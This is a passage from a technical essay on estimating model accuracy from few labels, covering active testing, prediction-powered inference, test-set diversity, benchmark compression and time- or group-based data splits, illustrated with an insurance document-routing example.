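| Private dataset, 0.44% | 500 | 418 | 632 |
| Private dataset, 0.44% | 2,500 | 486 | 453 |
| Breast cancer, 2.5% | 50 | 92 | 165 |
| Credit defaults, 18.9% | 500 | 102 | 142 |
| CIFAR-10, 18.8% | 750 | 162 | 159 |

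With 100 random labels on MNIST, the estimated error rate was typically off by about 1 percentage point, which was as large as the error rate itself. Stratified importance sampling cut this to about 0.33 points. Updating the sampling probabilities as labels came in reduced it further, so that 100 labels gave about as accurate an estimate as 1,030 random ones.

Importance sampling doesn't always beat random sampling when errors are rare. In the breast cancer data, the score was a poor guide to which cases the classifier got wrong, and importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling. Adding strata limited this loss because it fixed how many labels each part of the pool received.

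Some of these gains may be hard to reproduce. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro raised the score to a power that controls how strongly sampling favours uncertain cases, and that power ranges from 0.25 to 0.8 in the results above. A team with no labels yet can't tell which power will suit its data.

### Active testing

All the probabilities so far could be fixed before labelling began. In active testing, each label can change what the evaluator samples next. The evaluator needs a surrogate, a second model that predicts what the correct answers are likely to be. The steps are:

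1. Use the surrogate to predict the loss of the model under test on every unlabelled example.
2. Draw one example, with a probability proportional to its predicted loss.
3. Label it and record both the loss and the probability with which it was drawn.
4. Update the surrogate with the new label and repeat.

Predicted loss is high for examples on which the surrogate and the tested model disagree, so the procedure tends to pick them.

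Horvitz–Thompson weighting doesn't fit this procedure, because an example's overall inclusion probability depends on labels that nobody has seen yet. But the evaluator knows the selection probabilities at each step. At step m, the newest loss divided by its probability qₘ equals, on average, the total loss of the examples that were unlabelled before that step. Adding the losses recorded in earlier steps therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the pool's total loss.

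The levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE) combines the estimates from all the steps. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, write it as a weighted average of the M observed losses:

R̂ = (1/M) Σ vₘℓₘ, where vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × ( 1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1 )

With N − m + 1 examples left at step m, random sampling would set qₘ to 1/(N − m + 1). The bracket is then zero, every weight is 1, and LURE reduces to the ordinary average. With 400 labels from a pool of 10,000, the first example drawn has a weight of about 0.14 if it was ten times as likely to be drawn as under random sampling, and about 9.6 if it was a tenth as likely. The weights are also all 1 when the evaluator labels the whole pool, because there is no selection left to correct.

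Updating a surrogate after every label takes a lot of compute when the surrogate and the model being tested are both large language models. Berrada and colleagues instead put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and then left the surrogate unchanged. On four text-classification datasets, with 1 to 400 labels, this reduced squared error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling, so 100 labels chosen this way give about the same error as 147 random ones. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even for testing a model ten times its size.

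These results are for a logarithmic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the gain for plain accuracy could differ. The method also failed in one case, which used a 70-billion-parameter surrogate to test a model of the same size on SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences. Berrada and colleagues traced the failure to wrong labels in the dataset. When both models confidently give the right answer but the label is wrong, the recorded loss is large. Such an example was also unlikely to be drawn, so it probably gets a large weight.

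### Models that write out their answers

Most uses of language models involve generating text, not choosing among a few labels. Liu, Liu and colleagues adapted LURE to generated text in two ways in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), but neither version beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks with 100 labels. One version used the surrogate's uncertainty about each word, and the other used semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. Since a better measure of uncertainty didn't help, Liu and colleagues attributed the poor results to the weights. Stronger models often fail on questions that are easy for a weaker surrogate, and those failures get the largest weights.

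They replaced the individual weights with strata. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the evaluator sorts the questions into five strata by semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers vary in meaning. Strata with higher entropy get somewhat more labels.

| Benchmark | Tested model | Random labels | Stratified labels for the same precision | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen-3.5 9B | 200 | 144 | 28% |
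| MMLU-Pro | Qwen-3.5 4B | 340 | 266 | 22% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 27% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | Qwen-3-VL 4B | 80 | 68 | 15% |

The savings are modest partly because Liu and colleagues add a constant of 0.75 to each stratum's estimated standard deviation, which can't exceed 0.5. A question in the most uncertain stratum is therefore at most about 1.7 times (1.25/0.75) as likely to be sampled as one in the most certain stratum. Weights this close together prevent both the jumps seen with the two-stage procedure and the eightfold gains seen on MNIST.

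Better estimates of the standard deviations wouldn't help much. On MMLU-Redux with a smaller surrogate, the method's squared error averaged 83.7% of that of random sampling, compared with 82.8% for an allocation based on the true standard deviations. A larger reduction would require strata that better separate right answers from wrong ones. All four benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so the results don't extend to essays or open-ended conversation.

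### Adding cheap predictions to a few labels

Evaluators can also use predictions to calculate the estimate after drawing the sample. Suppose the insurance company has a larger model check all 10,000 routings. The model flags 900 as wrong, including 480 of the 580 real errors and 420 routings that were correct. The flags alone would put the error rate at 9%, which is far too high. The company can measure this bias by comparing the flags with the correct answers on a random sample of labelled documents. On average, the error rate in such a sample is 3.2 percentage points lower than the flag rate, and subtracting this difference from 9% gives 5.8%.

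*Prediction-powered inference* is the name for this method in machine learning. If fᵢ is the predicted loss on example i, the estimate from n random labels is

R̂ = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (ℓᵢ − fᵢ)

The first sum covers the whole pool and the second covers the labelled sample. Any bias in the predictions is added in the first term and subtracted in the second, so it cancels on average. This requires the labelled sample to be random. When Kawano and colleagues deliberately skewed their labelled sample, the correction was skewed too. If items are sampled with known unequal probabilities πᵢ, the evaluator replaces the second term with (1/N) Σ (ℓᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ, which is Horvitz–Thompson weighting applied to the prediction errors.

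Survey statisticians had used this formula for decades under the name "difference estimator". *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the new name, acknowledges that its estimator of an average is the difference estimator, and *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) makes the same point. The newer work extends the idea to quantities other than averages and to predictions from any machine-learning model. According to *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), predictions that are only modestly accurate for individuals can still help when they are cheap and real answers are expensive.

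How much the predictions help depends on how closely they follow the true losses. In the insurance example, the checker is right on about 95% of documents, yet with 400 random labels it lowers the standard error only from 1.17 to 1.13 points, because its false alarms add almost as much noise as its correct flags remove. The company can reduce this noise by multiplying every fᵢ in the formula by a number λ below 1, and the bias still cancels. With λ = 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.90 points, which a random sample without predictions would need about 680 labels to match.

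*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian et al., 2026) combines this correction with LURE. The method draws examples whose predicted loss is likely to be wrong, rather than examples whose loss is likely to be high. In 1,000 trials on each of several datasets, with up to 500 labels, it had a lower median squared error than random sampling or LURE alone in nearly every case. The main exception was Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, where using the predictions at full strength did about as well as random sampling.

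On the image datasets in that study, random sampling beat plain LURE. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues think this happened because the surrogate tracked the true losses poorly. The combined method was less sensitive to a poor surrogate because the predictions already accounted for part of each loss, so the large weights multiplied only the remainder.

Some evaluators skip the correction and average the surrogate's predicted losses over the whole pool. In the same experiments, this sometimes gave the smallest error at very low budgets, but any bias in the surrogate directly biased the estimate.

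Root mean squared error can hide a growing bias. In *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators*, Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026) ran an active-testing method on a text classifier whose true accuracy was 69.5%. With 60 to 100 labels, the method's average estimate was consistently too high, but its root mean squared error stayed at about 3.5 points because the variance was falling. Anyone trying such a method on a fully labelled dataset should therefore check its average estimate as well as its root mean squared error.

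### Poor predictors and the limits of the pool

Skalnes and Oberst tested how bad a predictor has to be before random sampling is better than targeted sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 labels to estimate averages from survey data, which involves the same calculations as estimating a model's error rate. They used the predictions to correct the estimates from both random and targeted samples, so the comparison isolates the effect of the sampling probabilities.

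One experiment used a model trained on Californians to decide whose income to look up in four other states. The model overestimated average income by 8% to 29%, but targeted sampling still reduced the typical error by 15% in every state. Another experiment used a model that predicted whether people approved of Donald Trump, distorted so that it put average approval at 65% when the true figure was 30%. Sampling the people it was least certain about made the typical error 86% larger than with random sampling. Making up for that would take about 3.5 times as many labels.

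A predictor can therefore be quite biased and still be useful for choosing examples, as long as it roughly identifies where its errors are. Using it is risky when its predictions are confident but wrong for a large part of the pool. In that case, Skalnes and Oberst recommend random sampling or a separate model for setting the probabilities.

Evaluators can also limit the LURE weights in advance by drawing some examples uniformly at random, as Ashouritaklimi and colleagues do. If a tenth of the draws are uniform, every example has at least a tenth of the chance it would have under uniform sampling, so no weight can exceed 10.

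A sample designed to include more of one model's likely errors may give a less precise estimate for another model. Suppose the company reuses its 400 labelled documents to test a second routing model, which also misroutes 5.8% of documents but does so equally often in both groups. The weighted estimate is still unbiased, but its standard error is 1.50 points, compared with 1.17 for a random sample. The company can compute the weighted estimate only if it has kept the inclusion probabilities with the labels. Without them, an analyst who saw the first model's 84 errors in 400 documents couldn't tell that its error rate wasn't 21%.

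All these methods estimate the error rate of the pool. If the share of suspicious documents rises from 10% in the pool to 20% next year, and the error rates within the two groups stay the same, the model's overall misrouting rate will rise from 5.8% to 9.6%.

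## How the diversity of a test set affects the accuracy it reports

Evaluators who don't know the future mix of inputs often try to compensate with a diverse test set. "Diverse" can mean that the set covers every kind of input in the target population, that it is balanced so that each kind has a similar share, or that it avoids near-duplicates. A set can have one of these properties without the others. A sample of the insurance company's archive covers all three kinds of document but is far from balanced, and a perfectly balanced set could include 333 nearly identical typed forms.

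The table shows each test set's estimate of model A's accuracy on next year's documents, which is actually 80%. Each test set has about 1,000 documents. The weighted figures use next year's mix of 40% typed forms, 40% photos and 20% handwriting. If a test set has no handwriting, its weighted figure can only give typed forms and photos half the weight each.

| Test set | Typed / photo / handwritten | Unweighted accuracy | Weighted accuracy | Standard error, weighted |
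|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the archive | 700 / 250 / 50 | 89% | 80% | 1.8 points |
| The same with no handwriting | 737 / 263 / 0 | 91.1% | 87.5% | 1.3 points |
| Equal thirds | 333 / 333 / 333 | 75% | 80% | 1.1 points |
| Archive with near-copies removed | 167 / 667 / 167 | 77.5% | 80% | 1.2 points |

### Coverage, balance and near-duplicates

Weighting can correct every defect in the table except a gap in coverage. The test set without handwriting overstates accuracy by 7.5 points, and its standard error is smaller than the archive sample's, so the company can't detect the bias from the result. Even 50 handwritten pages are enough to remove the bias, but the estimate is then noisy.

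Balancing the test set affects the variance of the weighted accuracy but not its bias. In the earlier comparison of allocations, equal thirds cut the standard error from 1.8 points to 1.1. If the company skips the weighting, balancing biases the result, because the unweighted 75% is the accuracy for a company that receives all three kinds equally often.

The last row of the table assumes that 7,000 of the archive's 10,000 documents are typed forms, most of them nearly identical, and that removing near-copies leaves 500 typed forms, 2,000 photos and 500 handwritten pages. The company should delete the extra copy when someone has scanned a page twice by mistake. But when thousands of customers fill in the same form, the repetition shows how common that form is, and deleting the copies makes typed forms look rare.

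Weighting by kind may not fully correct for this. The typed forms that remain are mostly unusual ones, which are probably harder to read. If model A reads 85% of them correctly instead of 95%, the weighted figure drops from 80% to 76%. A safer procedure is to keep one random document from each group of near-copies and weight it by the size of the group. This makes the estimate unbiased for the archive.

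Removing near-copies can save a lot of labelling when the model handles all the copies alike, as the design effect showed for prompts written from one template. But if the model's results on similar documents are only weakly related, each discarded document would have added nearly as much information as an unrelated one.

### Testing the Lincoln Laboratory claim

In the Lincoln Laboratory report, Brown and colleagues state in a plot caption that more diversity reduces bias. In the insurance example, whether it does depends on the target population. The score of 75% from equal thirds is 5 points too low for next year's documents, while the archive sample's unweighted 89% is 9 points too high, so the more diverse set is closer. But if next year's documents had the same mix as the archive, equal thirds would be 14 points too low and the archive sample would be right on average.

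Sampling in equal thirds gives the closer estimate whenever model A's true accuracy is below 82%, the midpoint between 75% and 89%. The company can't tell whether the true accuracy is below 82% without estimating the future mix, and with that estimate it could weight the results instead.

Adding variety to an existing test set can also overcorrect the reported accuracy. Suppose the company starts with 1,000 archive documents and adds handwritten pages. With 300 extra pages, the unweighted score falls from 89% to the true accuracy of 80%. With 1,000 extra pages, it falls to 69.5%, which is further from the truth than the original score. The weighted score averages 80% however many pages are added.

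The caption is therefore right if the added examples fill a gap in coverage and the evaluator then weights the results, which is closer to what the report's main text advises. Brown and colleagues also suggest measuring performance separately under different conditions, even when their relative likelihood is uncertain. This requires enough examples from each condition, which is a good reason to balance the test set.

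### Selecting prompts that are far apart

The makers of language-model benchmarks often have no list of kinds to balance, so some methods look for diversity in the text itself. Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, shrink a benchmark by keeping only prompts that are far enough apart in meaning:

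1. Turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. Choose a threshold distance, such as the one below which the closest 20% of all pairs fall.
3. Connect every two prompts whose distance is no greater than the threshold.
4. Keep the largest possible set of prompts in which no two are connected.

Mathematicians call the result of the last step a maximum independent set. If five prompts form a chain, each connected only to the ones beside it, the maximum independent set is the first, third and fifth. The second and fourth are also unconnected, but they make a smaller set. Finding the largest set gets very hard as the number of prompts grows, so programs often approximate it. A simple program picks the prompt with the fewest connections, deletes the prompts connected to it, and repeats with those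 that remain.

A threshold at 20% treats many prompts as redundant even though they are not near-copies. In a benchmark of 1,000 prompts, the average prompt is connected to about 200 others. Choosing a prompt from a crowded region rules out many more prompts than choosing an isolated one, so the largest set tends to over-represent unusual prompts.

Kjorvezir and colleagues tested the method with published results for 66 language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For each of four benchmarks, they compared their recommended version with 1,000 random subsets of the same size. The errors in the table are average differences, in accuracy points, between a model's score on the subset and its score on the full benchmark. The rank correlation is 1 when the models rank in the same order on the subset as on the full benchmark.

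| Benchmark | Prompts kept | Error, diverse subset | Error, random subsets | Rank correlation, diverse | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 116 of 446 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| IFEval | 200 of 541 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| MMLU-Pro | 284 of 1,000 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 0.985 | 0.992 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | 332 of 1,000 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The diverse subsets ranked the models almost as well as the random ones but had errors 1.6 to 3 times as large. On GPQA, chance could explain part of the difference. By a rough calculation from the averages, a single model's score on a random subset would be off by at least 4.8 points about 20% of the time. On Omni-MATH, that would happen only about 2% of the time, so the larger error there is probably due to bias.

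The likely source is a change in the mix of subjects and difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a nearly identical version of the method cut the share of maths questions from 12.5% to 6.4% and physics from 11.8% to 6.4%, while biology rose from 5.9% to 11.7%. On Omni-MATH, subsets chosen with stricter thresholds had an average difficulty rating of 4.3 to 4.6, compared with 4.9 for the full benchmark. Such changes tend to move every model's score in the same direction, which is why the ranking is preserved.

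Kjorvezir and colleagues call the method's error unbiased because the signed differences average only +0.8 points across all the versions they tried. But upward shifts on one benchmark can cancel downward shifts on another in that average. A team that adopts one subset gets that subset's shift every time it runs the test.

They also checked whether the discarded prompts were redundant. They paired each one with the kept prompt closest in meaning and compared the share of the 66 models that solved each. The correlation between these shares was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the benchmark. On GPQA, a model got the same result on both prompts 58.2% of the time, compared with 57.7% for pairs matched only on category and difficulty. Similarity in meaning therefore added almost nothing to what category and difficulty already predicted about a model's results.

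The design effect gives a rough estimate of how much information is lost by removing near-duplicates. If 0.21 were the intraclass correlation, two neighbouring prompts would carry as much information as about 1.65 independent ones, so discarding one would lose most of the information in an independent prompt. In the school maths problems that Qiu studied, the correlation within a template was about 0.74, so two variants carried only as much information as about 1.15 independent problems. Removing near-duplicates therefore makes much more sense for variants of one template than for questions on similar subjects.

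### Other selection methods compared with random sampling

Ling and colleagues reached a similar result in November 2026, in the 70-benchmark comparison described earlier. On 12 text benchmarks, they tested four methods that used only the prompts to select 20% of the questions. One selected a maximum independent set, another chose prompts so that every question in the benchmark was close to a chosen one, a third repeatedly chose the prompt farthest from its last choice, and the fourth used a language model's internal attention patterns. These subsets often had much larger errors than random ones, and the errors varied widely between benchmarks. All four methods gave every selected question the same weight.

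Even with weights, an estimate can be inaccurate if the questions chosen from each group don't represent it well. The Anchor Points method groups questions by which earlier models answered them correctly, keeps the most central question in each group, and weights it by the group's size. Ling and colleagues tested it on the 44 text benchmarks, using five models' answers to form the groups. When the share of questions kept rose from 2% to 50%, the method's average error fell only from 7.7 points to 4.7, while that of random sampling fell from 7.4 to 1.1. An error that remains large as the sample grows is a sign of bias. The central question in a group may be easier or harder than the rest, and five models' answers provide little information for forming groups.

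Careful selection can still beat random sampling. Ling and colleagues' method, BestRand, picks the best of many random subsets. It beat random sampling on the text benchmarks and on ten benchmarks for AI agents, where its average error was 5.43 points, compared with 6.14 for random sampling. BestRand uses selection to avoid unlucky draws, and because all its candidates are random subsets, it has no built-in preference for unusual questions. When the researchers built the subsets with older models and tested newer ones, only BestRand, of the methods that learned from past answers, did no worse than random sampling.

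### Sampling company traffic by template

Near-duplicates are a bigger problem in live traffic than in most benchmarks because software sends many of the requests. An application might insert each customer's message into the same long set of instructions, thousands of times a day. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, when they built a test set for a company platform that serves more than 200 internal applications. They drew the test set from about 100,000 requests a month.

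Their sampler replaces numbers, identifiers and long quoted strings with placeholders, then groups nearly identical requests into templates. Each template's share of the test set is proportional to the square root of its number of requests. Within a template, the sampler picks requests that differ as much as possible in the text behind the placeholders.

They measured diversity by the average distance between two prompts in the sample. The distance is 0 for prompts that use the same words in the same proportions and 1 for prompts with no words in common, and rare words count for more. To measure how far the sample had moved from production traffic, they used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two sets of shares. If kind k has share pₖ in one mix and qₖ in the other, and mₖ is the average of the two, a common form of the distance is

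D = √( ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ/mₖ) )

The distance between two mixes is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no kind in common. In the insurance example, next year's mix is 0.28 from the archive's and 0.13 from equal thirds. The distance does not measure the error in accuracy. The earlier test set of 60% typed forms, 10% photos and 30% handwriting is 0.30 from next year's mix, yet it happened to give exactly the right accuracy for model A.

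In the next table, the first column of figures shows diversity and the others show Jensen–Shannon distances from production. "Service" is the application that sent the request. The greedy method starts with a random request and keeps adding the one farthest from everything already chosen.

| Sampling method | Diversity | Model requested | Prompt length | Service | Type of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
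| Random | 0.653 | 0.001 | 0.083 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Greedy | 0.944 | 0.403 | 0.295 | 0.683 | 0.019 |
| By template | 0.953 | 0.122 | 0.098 | 0.281 | 0.015 |

Sampling by template gave slightly more diversity than the greedy method and stayed much closer to production. Tsymboi and colleagues describe it as improving coverage "without sacrificing representativeness", but their figures show that it sacrificed some, though less than the greedy method did. Its distance from production by service, 0.281, is about the same as the distance between the insurance company's archive and next year's documents, where the mismatch put model A's accuracy off by nine points. The effect here could be smaller or larger, depending on how much the quality of the answers varies between services.

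Much of the shift comes from sampling each template in proportion to the square root of its request count. Suppose half of the traffic is 10,000 requests from one large template, and the other half comes from 100 small templates with 100 requests each. A test set of 1,100 requests would then contain 100 from the large template and 10 from each small one, so the small templates would make up 91% of the test set. If a model handles 95% of requests from the large template correctly and 75% of the others, its true accuracy is 85%, but its unweighted score will be about 77%.

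Weighting the sampled requests corrects this. Each one from the large template counts as 100 requests and each of the others counts as 10, which restores the two halves and the 85%. The square-root rule is then a reasonable compromise, because it samples common templates more than rare ones without using most of the labels on one template. But weighting by template doesn't correct for how requests are chosen within each template. Picking the most varied ones favours unusual inserted text, which drawing them at random would avoid.

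Tsymboi and colleagues don't mention such weights when they describe the benchmark. Their model scored 69.6 on it, and a model about seven times as large scored 65.8. The scoring checks classification and information-extraction answers against reference answers, and compares summaries and other generated text with a baseline's. Without weights, the scores reflect the benchmark's mix of requests. If the smaller model's advantage came mainly from rare templates, its lead would be smaller in production or might disappear.

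### Where deliberate selection helps

Deliberate selection is most useful for finding rare kinds of input. If a kind makes up 1% of the pool, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it entirely. Kjorvezir and colleagues selected subsets without using category labels, and the ones they recommended had more even category shares than 96% of random subsets on GPQA, 92% on MMLU-Pro and over 99% on Omni-MATH. One or two examples of a rare kind can reveal a failure, but they are too few to show how often it happens. Pruning too heavily can also remove rare kinds. The strictest threshold left an average of only 11 prompts, and Kjorvezir and colleagues warn that this could drop important capabilities from a safety test.

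An evaluator can get much of the benefit of diversity without the bias by using similarity to form strata rather than to pick examples. The insurance company could group its archived documents by appearance, draw at random from every group, and weight the results by group size. The test set would then include unusual documents and still be a probability sample.

Kjorvezir and colleagues also argue that their subsets are reproducible. When they reran the search from different random starting points, their recommended version ranked the models almost identically each time. A team can make a random subset just as reproducible by publishing the list of questions, so this advantage matters mainly when outsiders want to check that nobody redrew the sample until a favoured model won. Even then, someone could try many embeddings and thresholds and keep the most flattering result. Kjorvezir and colleagues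 recommend fixing and publishing these settings before testing any models.

A selected set can sometimes predict something that the full benchmark measures poorly. *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026) tested 18 audio models on about 16,000 benchmark items and collected 776 satisfaction ratings from people who had each talked with one of seven of the models for ten minutes. The full benchmark's ordinary score correlated at 0.851 with average satisfaction. Many unhappy users complained of robotic speech or long-winded answers, while the benchmarks mostly reward correctness.

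Gan and colleagues then chose 100 varied items, using their sound, meaning and the models' scores on them, and fitted a weight to each item so that the weighted score predicted satisfaction. The correlation rose to 0.978, compared with 0.949 when they fitted weights to the full benchmark. The full benchmark contains those 100 items, so with enough rated models, a regression could give the rest zero weight. But only seven models were rated, which is far too few to determine which of 16,000 items matter, so choosing a small set beforehand made the problem easier.

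Seven models are also too few to show how well the method would work on new ones. Gan and colleagues left one model out each time they fitted the weights, but they calculated the correlation over all seven, including the six used for fitting. They acknowledge that this inflates the figures and consider only the comparison between methods fair. The result is good evidence that weights matter when the quantity of interest differs from the benchmark score, but it doesn't show that 100 chosen items would estimate a model's accuracy better than the full benchmark.

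Items chosen to estimate one measure may also give poor estimates of others. In *HoloCosm*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 15 benchmark set-ups that score models on several measures, such as a driving test that records both success and smoothness. They used five existing methods to select 20% of the items according to one measure, then estimated scores on the others. Depending on the method, the selected items gave worse estimates than random ones in 70.5% to 97.7% of these comparisons. Selecting for all the measures at once gave an average error 35% below that of random sampling, but the evaluator has to know the measures in advance. If the insurance company may later want to know how often a model misreads names or how long it takes per page, a random sample is the safer choice.

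## Splitting an existing dataset to imitate future data

An evaluator who can't collect new examples has to hold out part of an existing dataset to stand in for future data. The model trains on the rest, so the choice of what to hold out determines how similar the test examples are to the training examples. If the test examples are more similar to the training examples than future inputs will be, the score is usually too high.

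Suppose the insurance company trains model C on handwritten pages from its archive. The model reads 80% of pages correctly when it has trained on other pages by the same customer, and 60% when it hasn't. If the company holds out pages at random, about three-quarters of the test pages are by customers who also appear in the training data, so the score averages 75%. If it holds out every page from some customers, the score averages 60%. Next year, 30% of the handwritten pages will come from customers in the training data, so the model's true accuracy will be 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 60% = 66%. The random split overestimates this by 9 points, and the split by customer underestimates it by 6.

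| Split | Procedure | Future it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Shuffle the examples and hold out a fixed share, such as 20% | More examples from the same period and sources |
| By time | Train on everything before a cut-off date and test on what follows | The next weeks or months |
| By source or person | Hold out every example from some customers, hospitals or devices | New customers, hospitals or devices |
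| By cluster | Group similar examples and hold out whole groups | Inputs of unfamiliar types |
| By spatial block | Divide a map into squares and hold out whole squares | Regions with no training data |
| Adversarial | Search for the division that makes training and test data as different as possible | An unusually large change of no particular kind |

All of these methods only rearrange the existing data. The archive has no doctors' notes, so no split of it can show how well model C will perform on them. A split also controls only the training that the evaluator carries out. If a developer adapts a model already trained on much of the internet, a split can't undo that model's earlier exposure to public test examples.

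### Holding out people and sources

*How (and why) to create a good validation set* (Thomas, 2017) gives the example of an insurer that wants to sort photos of drivers into categories such as texting, eating and looking ahead. The dataset has several photos of each driver, some of them nearly identical, and a random split puts photos of the same driver in both the training and test sets. The insurer will mostly use the model on drivers who aren't in the dataset, so it should test on drivers whose photos are all held out of training. It can do this by shuffling and splitting the list of drivers instead of the list of photos.

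How much this matters varies greatly between datasets. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 142 tabular datasets, tried random splits on two datasets that call for grouped splits. On one of them, almost every model's error fell to about zero. Random splits also changed which models looked best. The rank correlation between model rankings under the two kinds of split was only 0.60 on one dataset and 0.49 on the other.

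By contrast, *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) found an AUC gap of only 0.01 between random splits of an ad-click dataset and splits that kept each ad's records together. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Three datasets are too few to establish a typical effect, and more evidence is hard to get because, as Roth notes, most public datasets lose their ID columns when uploaded.

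It isn't always obvious which examples belong together. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes models that predict which lines of a program its developers will remove first, measured by concordance, the share of pairs of lines that a model puts in the right order. Holding out whole files gave 0.83, but this split can put related lines in both the training and test sets, because programmers often change several files in one commit (a saved batch of changes) and lines from the same commit tend to be kept or removed together. Holding out whole commits gave about 0.75, close to the 0.72 that the model achieved on later data. Holding out whole projects gave the lowest figures, but those apply to projects the model has never seen, so a team that will keep using the model on its own projects doesn't need them.

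If the score falls steeply as the groups get larger, as it does here between files and commits, the smaller groups are probably letting related examples end up on both sides of the split. The insurance company could compare splits by page, claim and customer in the same way.

### Holding out the latest data

Random and time-based splits give the most different results when neighbouring records are almost identical. Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, predicted the fuel consumption of a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker from sensor readings taken once a second. They trained each model on 80% of the readings and tested it on the other 20%, first choosing the test readings at random and then using the latest ones. The table gives the root mean squared error in litres per hour and R², which is 1 for perfect predictions,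 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average, and negative for a worse one.

| Model | R², random | R², by time | Error, random | Error, by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.99 | −0.36 | 17 | 188 |
| XGBoost | 0.98 | −0.10 | 23 | 169 |
| Ridge regression | 0.80 | 0.84 | 77 | 65 |

The first two models combine many decision trees and can memorize fine detail. Under a random split, they had almost always trained on the seconds just before and after a test reading, so they only had to fill in the gap between known readings. Ridge regression, a simple linear model, couldn't memorize as much and did slightly better on the later data. A random split would have led the coast guard to choose the worst of the three models.

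Repeating the random split ten times didn't reveal the problem. The error varied by less than 0.08 litres per hour, because all ten splits had the same flaw.

One ship with a reading every second is an extreme case. Roth looked for more typical cases among public datasets with genuine timestamps and found 14 outside finance. Time-based tests usually train on less data in the early rounds, which by itself lowers the score, so Roth compared each one with a shuffled version that used the same amounts of training data. Random splits overstated AUC by 0.023 on average and gave the higher score in 57% of the datasets. On 92 datasets of currency prices, where past prices should barely help predict later ones, the difference was −0.006. The 0.023 average therefore seems to reflect real change over time, but on many datasets the choice of split made little difference.

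Even a small effect on scores can change a comparison between models. *TabReD* (2024) compared random and time-based splits of equal size on industry datasets covering subjects such as delivery times and house prices. On several of them, XGBoost's lead over neural networks shrank when the test data came from a later period. Researchers can rarely check for this, because few datasets have the timestamps needed for a time-based split. Of the 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks that *TabReD* examined, 53 might have drifted while being collected, but only 15 datasets had those timestamps.

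A single cut-off date tests only one stretch of the future, which could be unusually easy or hard. There are several ways to get more than one test from the same record:

- **Contiguous blocks.** Cut the record into, say, five consecutive blocks and test on each in turn, training on the other four. This separates most neighbouring records, but the model often trains on data from after the test period.
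- **Expanding window.** Train on everything up to a date, test on the next stretch, then move the date forward and repeat. The model never trains on later data, though the early rounds have less to train on.
- **Separate blocks.** Cut the record into blocks, then train on the first part of each block and test on its last part. The results show how much performance varies between seasons or voyages.

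Chittamuru and colleagues tried all three methods. With separate blocks, ridge regression had an average R² of −12, yet errors in litres per hour were often smaller than with the other methods. This is probably because R² compares a model with the average of the test period. A ship that holds a steady speed burns fuel at a nearly constant rate, so the average over a short period predicts its fuel use very well. Evaluators who test on short periods should also report errors in their original units.

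The split should also copy any delay before labels arrive. For the two-year loans in Hand's example, the bank would have to train on loans at least two years older than those in the test set.

A time-based test set doesn't require a time-based validation set. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) always tested on the latest data and changed only how the earlier data was divided between training and validation. Validating on a random part of the earlier data gave test scores about 2.2% better than the usual method of validating on its most recent part, mainly because the model could then train on recent examples. But the standard deviation between runs was also about 2.5 times as large on average. Training on the most recent part and validating on the oldest gave the same improvement with only 17% more variation. Because training on recent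 examples helps, a team that has measured a model's accuracy on the latest data can then retrain it on all the data before deploying it.

### Holding out clusters of similar molecules

Chemists train models to predict whether a new molecule will dissolve, poison cells or reach the brain. Chemical datasets contain many variants of the same compound, so a random split tests a model largely on molecules similar to those it trained on. The usual remedy is a scaffold split, which keeps all molecules with the same scaffold together in either the training set or the test set. A molecule's scaffold is its rings and the links between them, without the side chains.

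The effect of scaffold splits differs widely between datasets. For predicting which molecules cross from the blood into the brain, *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability* (2026) reports that AUC fell only from 0.972 with random splits to 0.959 with scaffold splits. The 2,039 molecules had 1,102 scaffolds, or fewer than two molecules per scaffold on average, so most had few close relatives for the split to separate. *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026) reports much larger effects for a standard type of model. Scaffold splits raised its error by 38% on ESOL, a dataset of solubility in water, and by 83% on FreeSolv, a dataset of the energy released when molecules dissolve. FreeSolv has only 642 molecules, and these figures are averages of only three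 runs, so the 83% could be far off.

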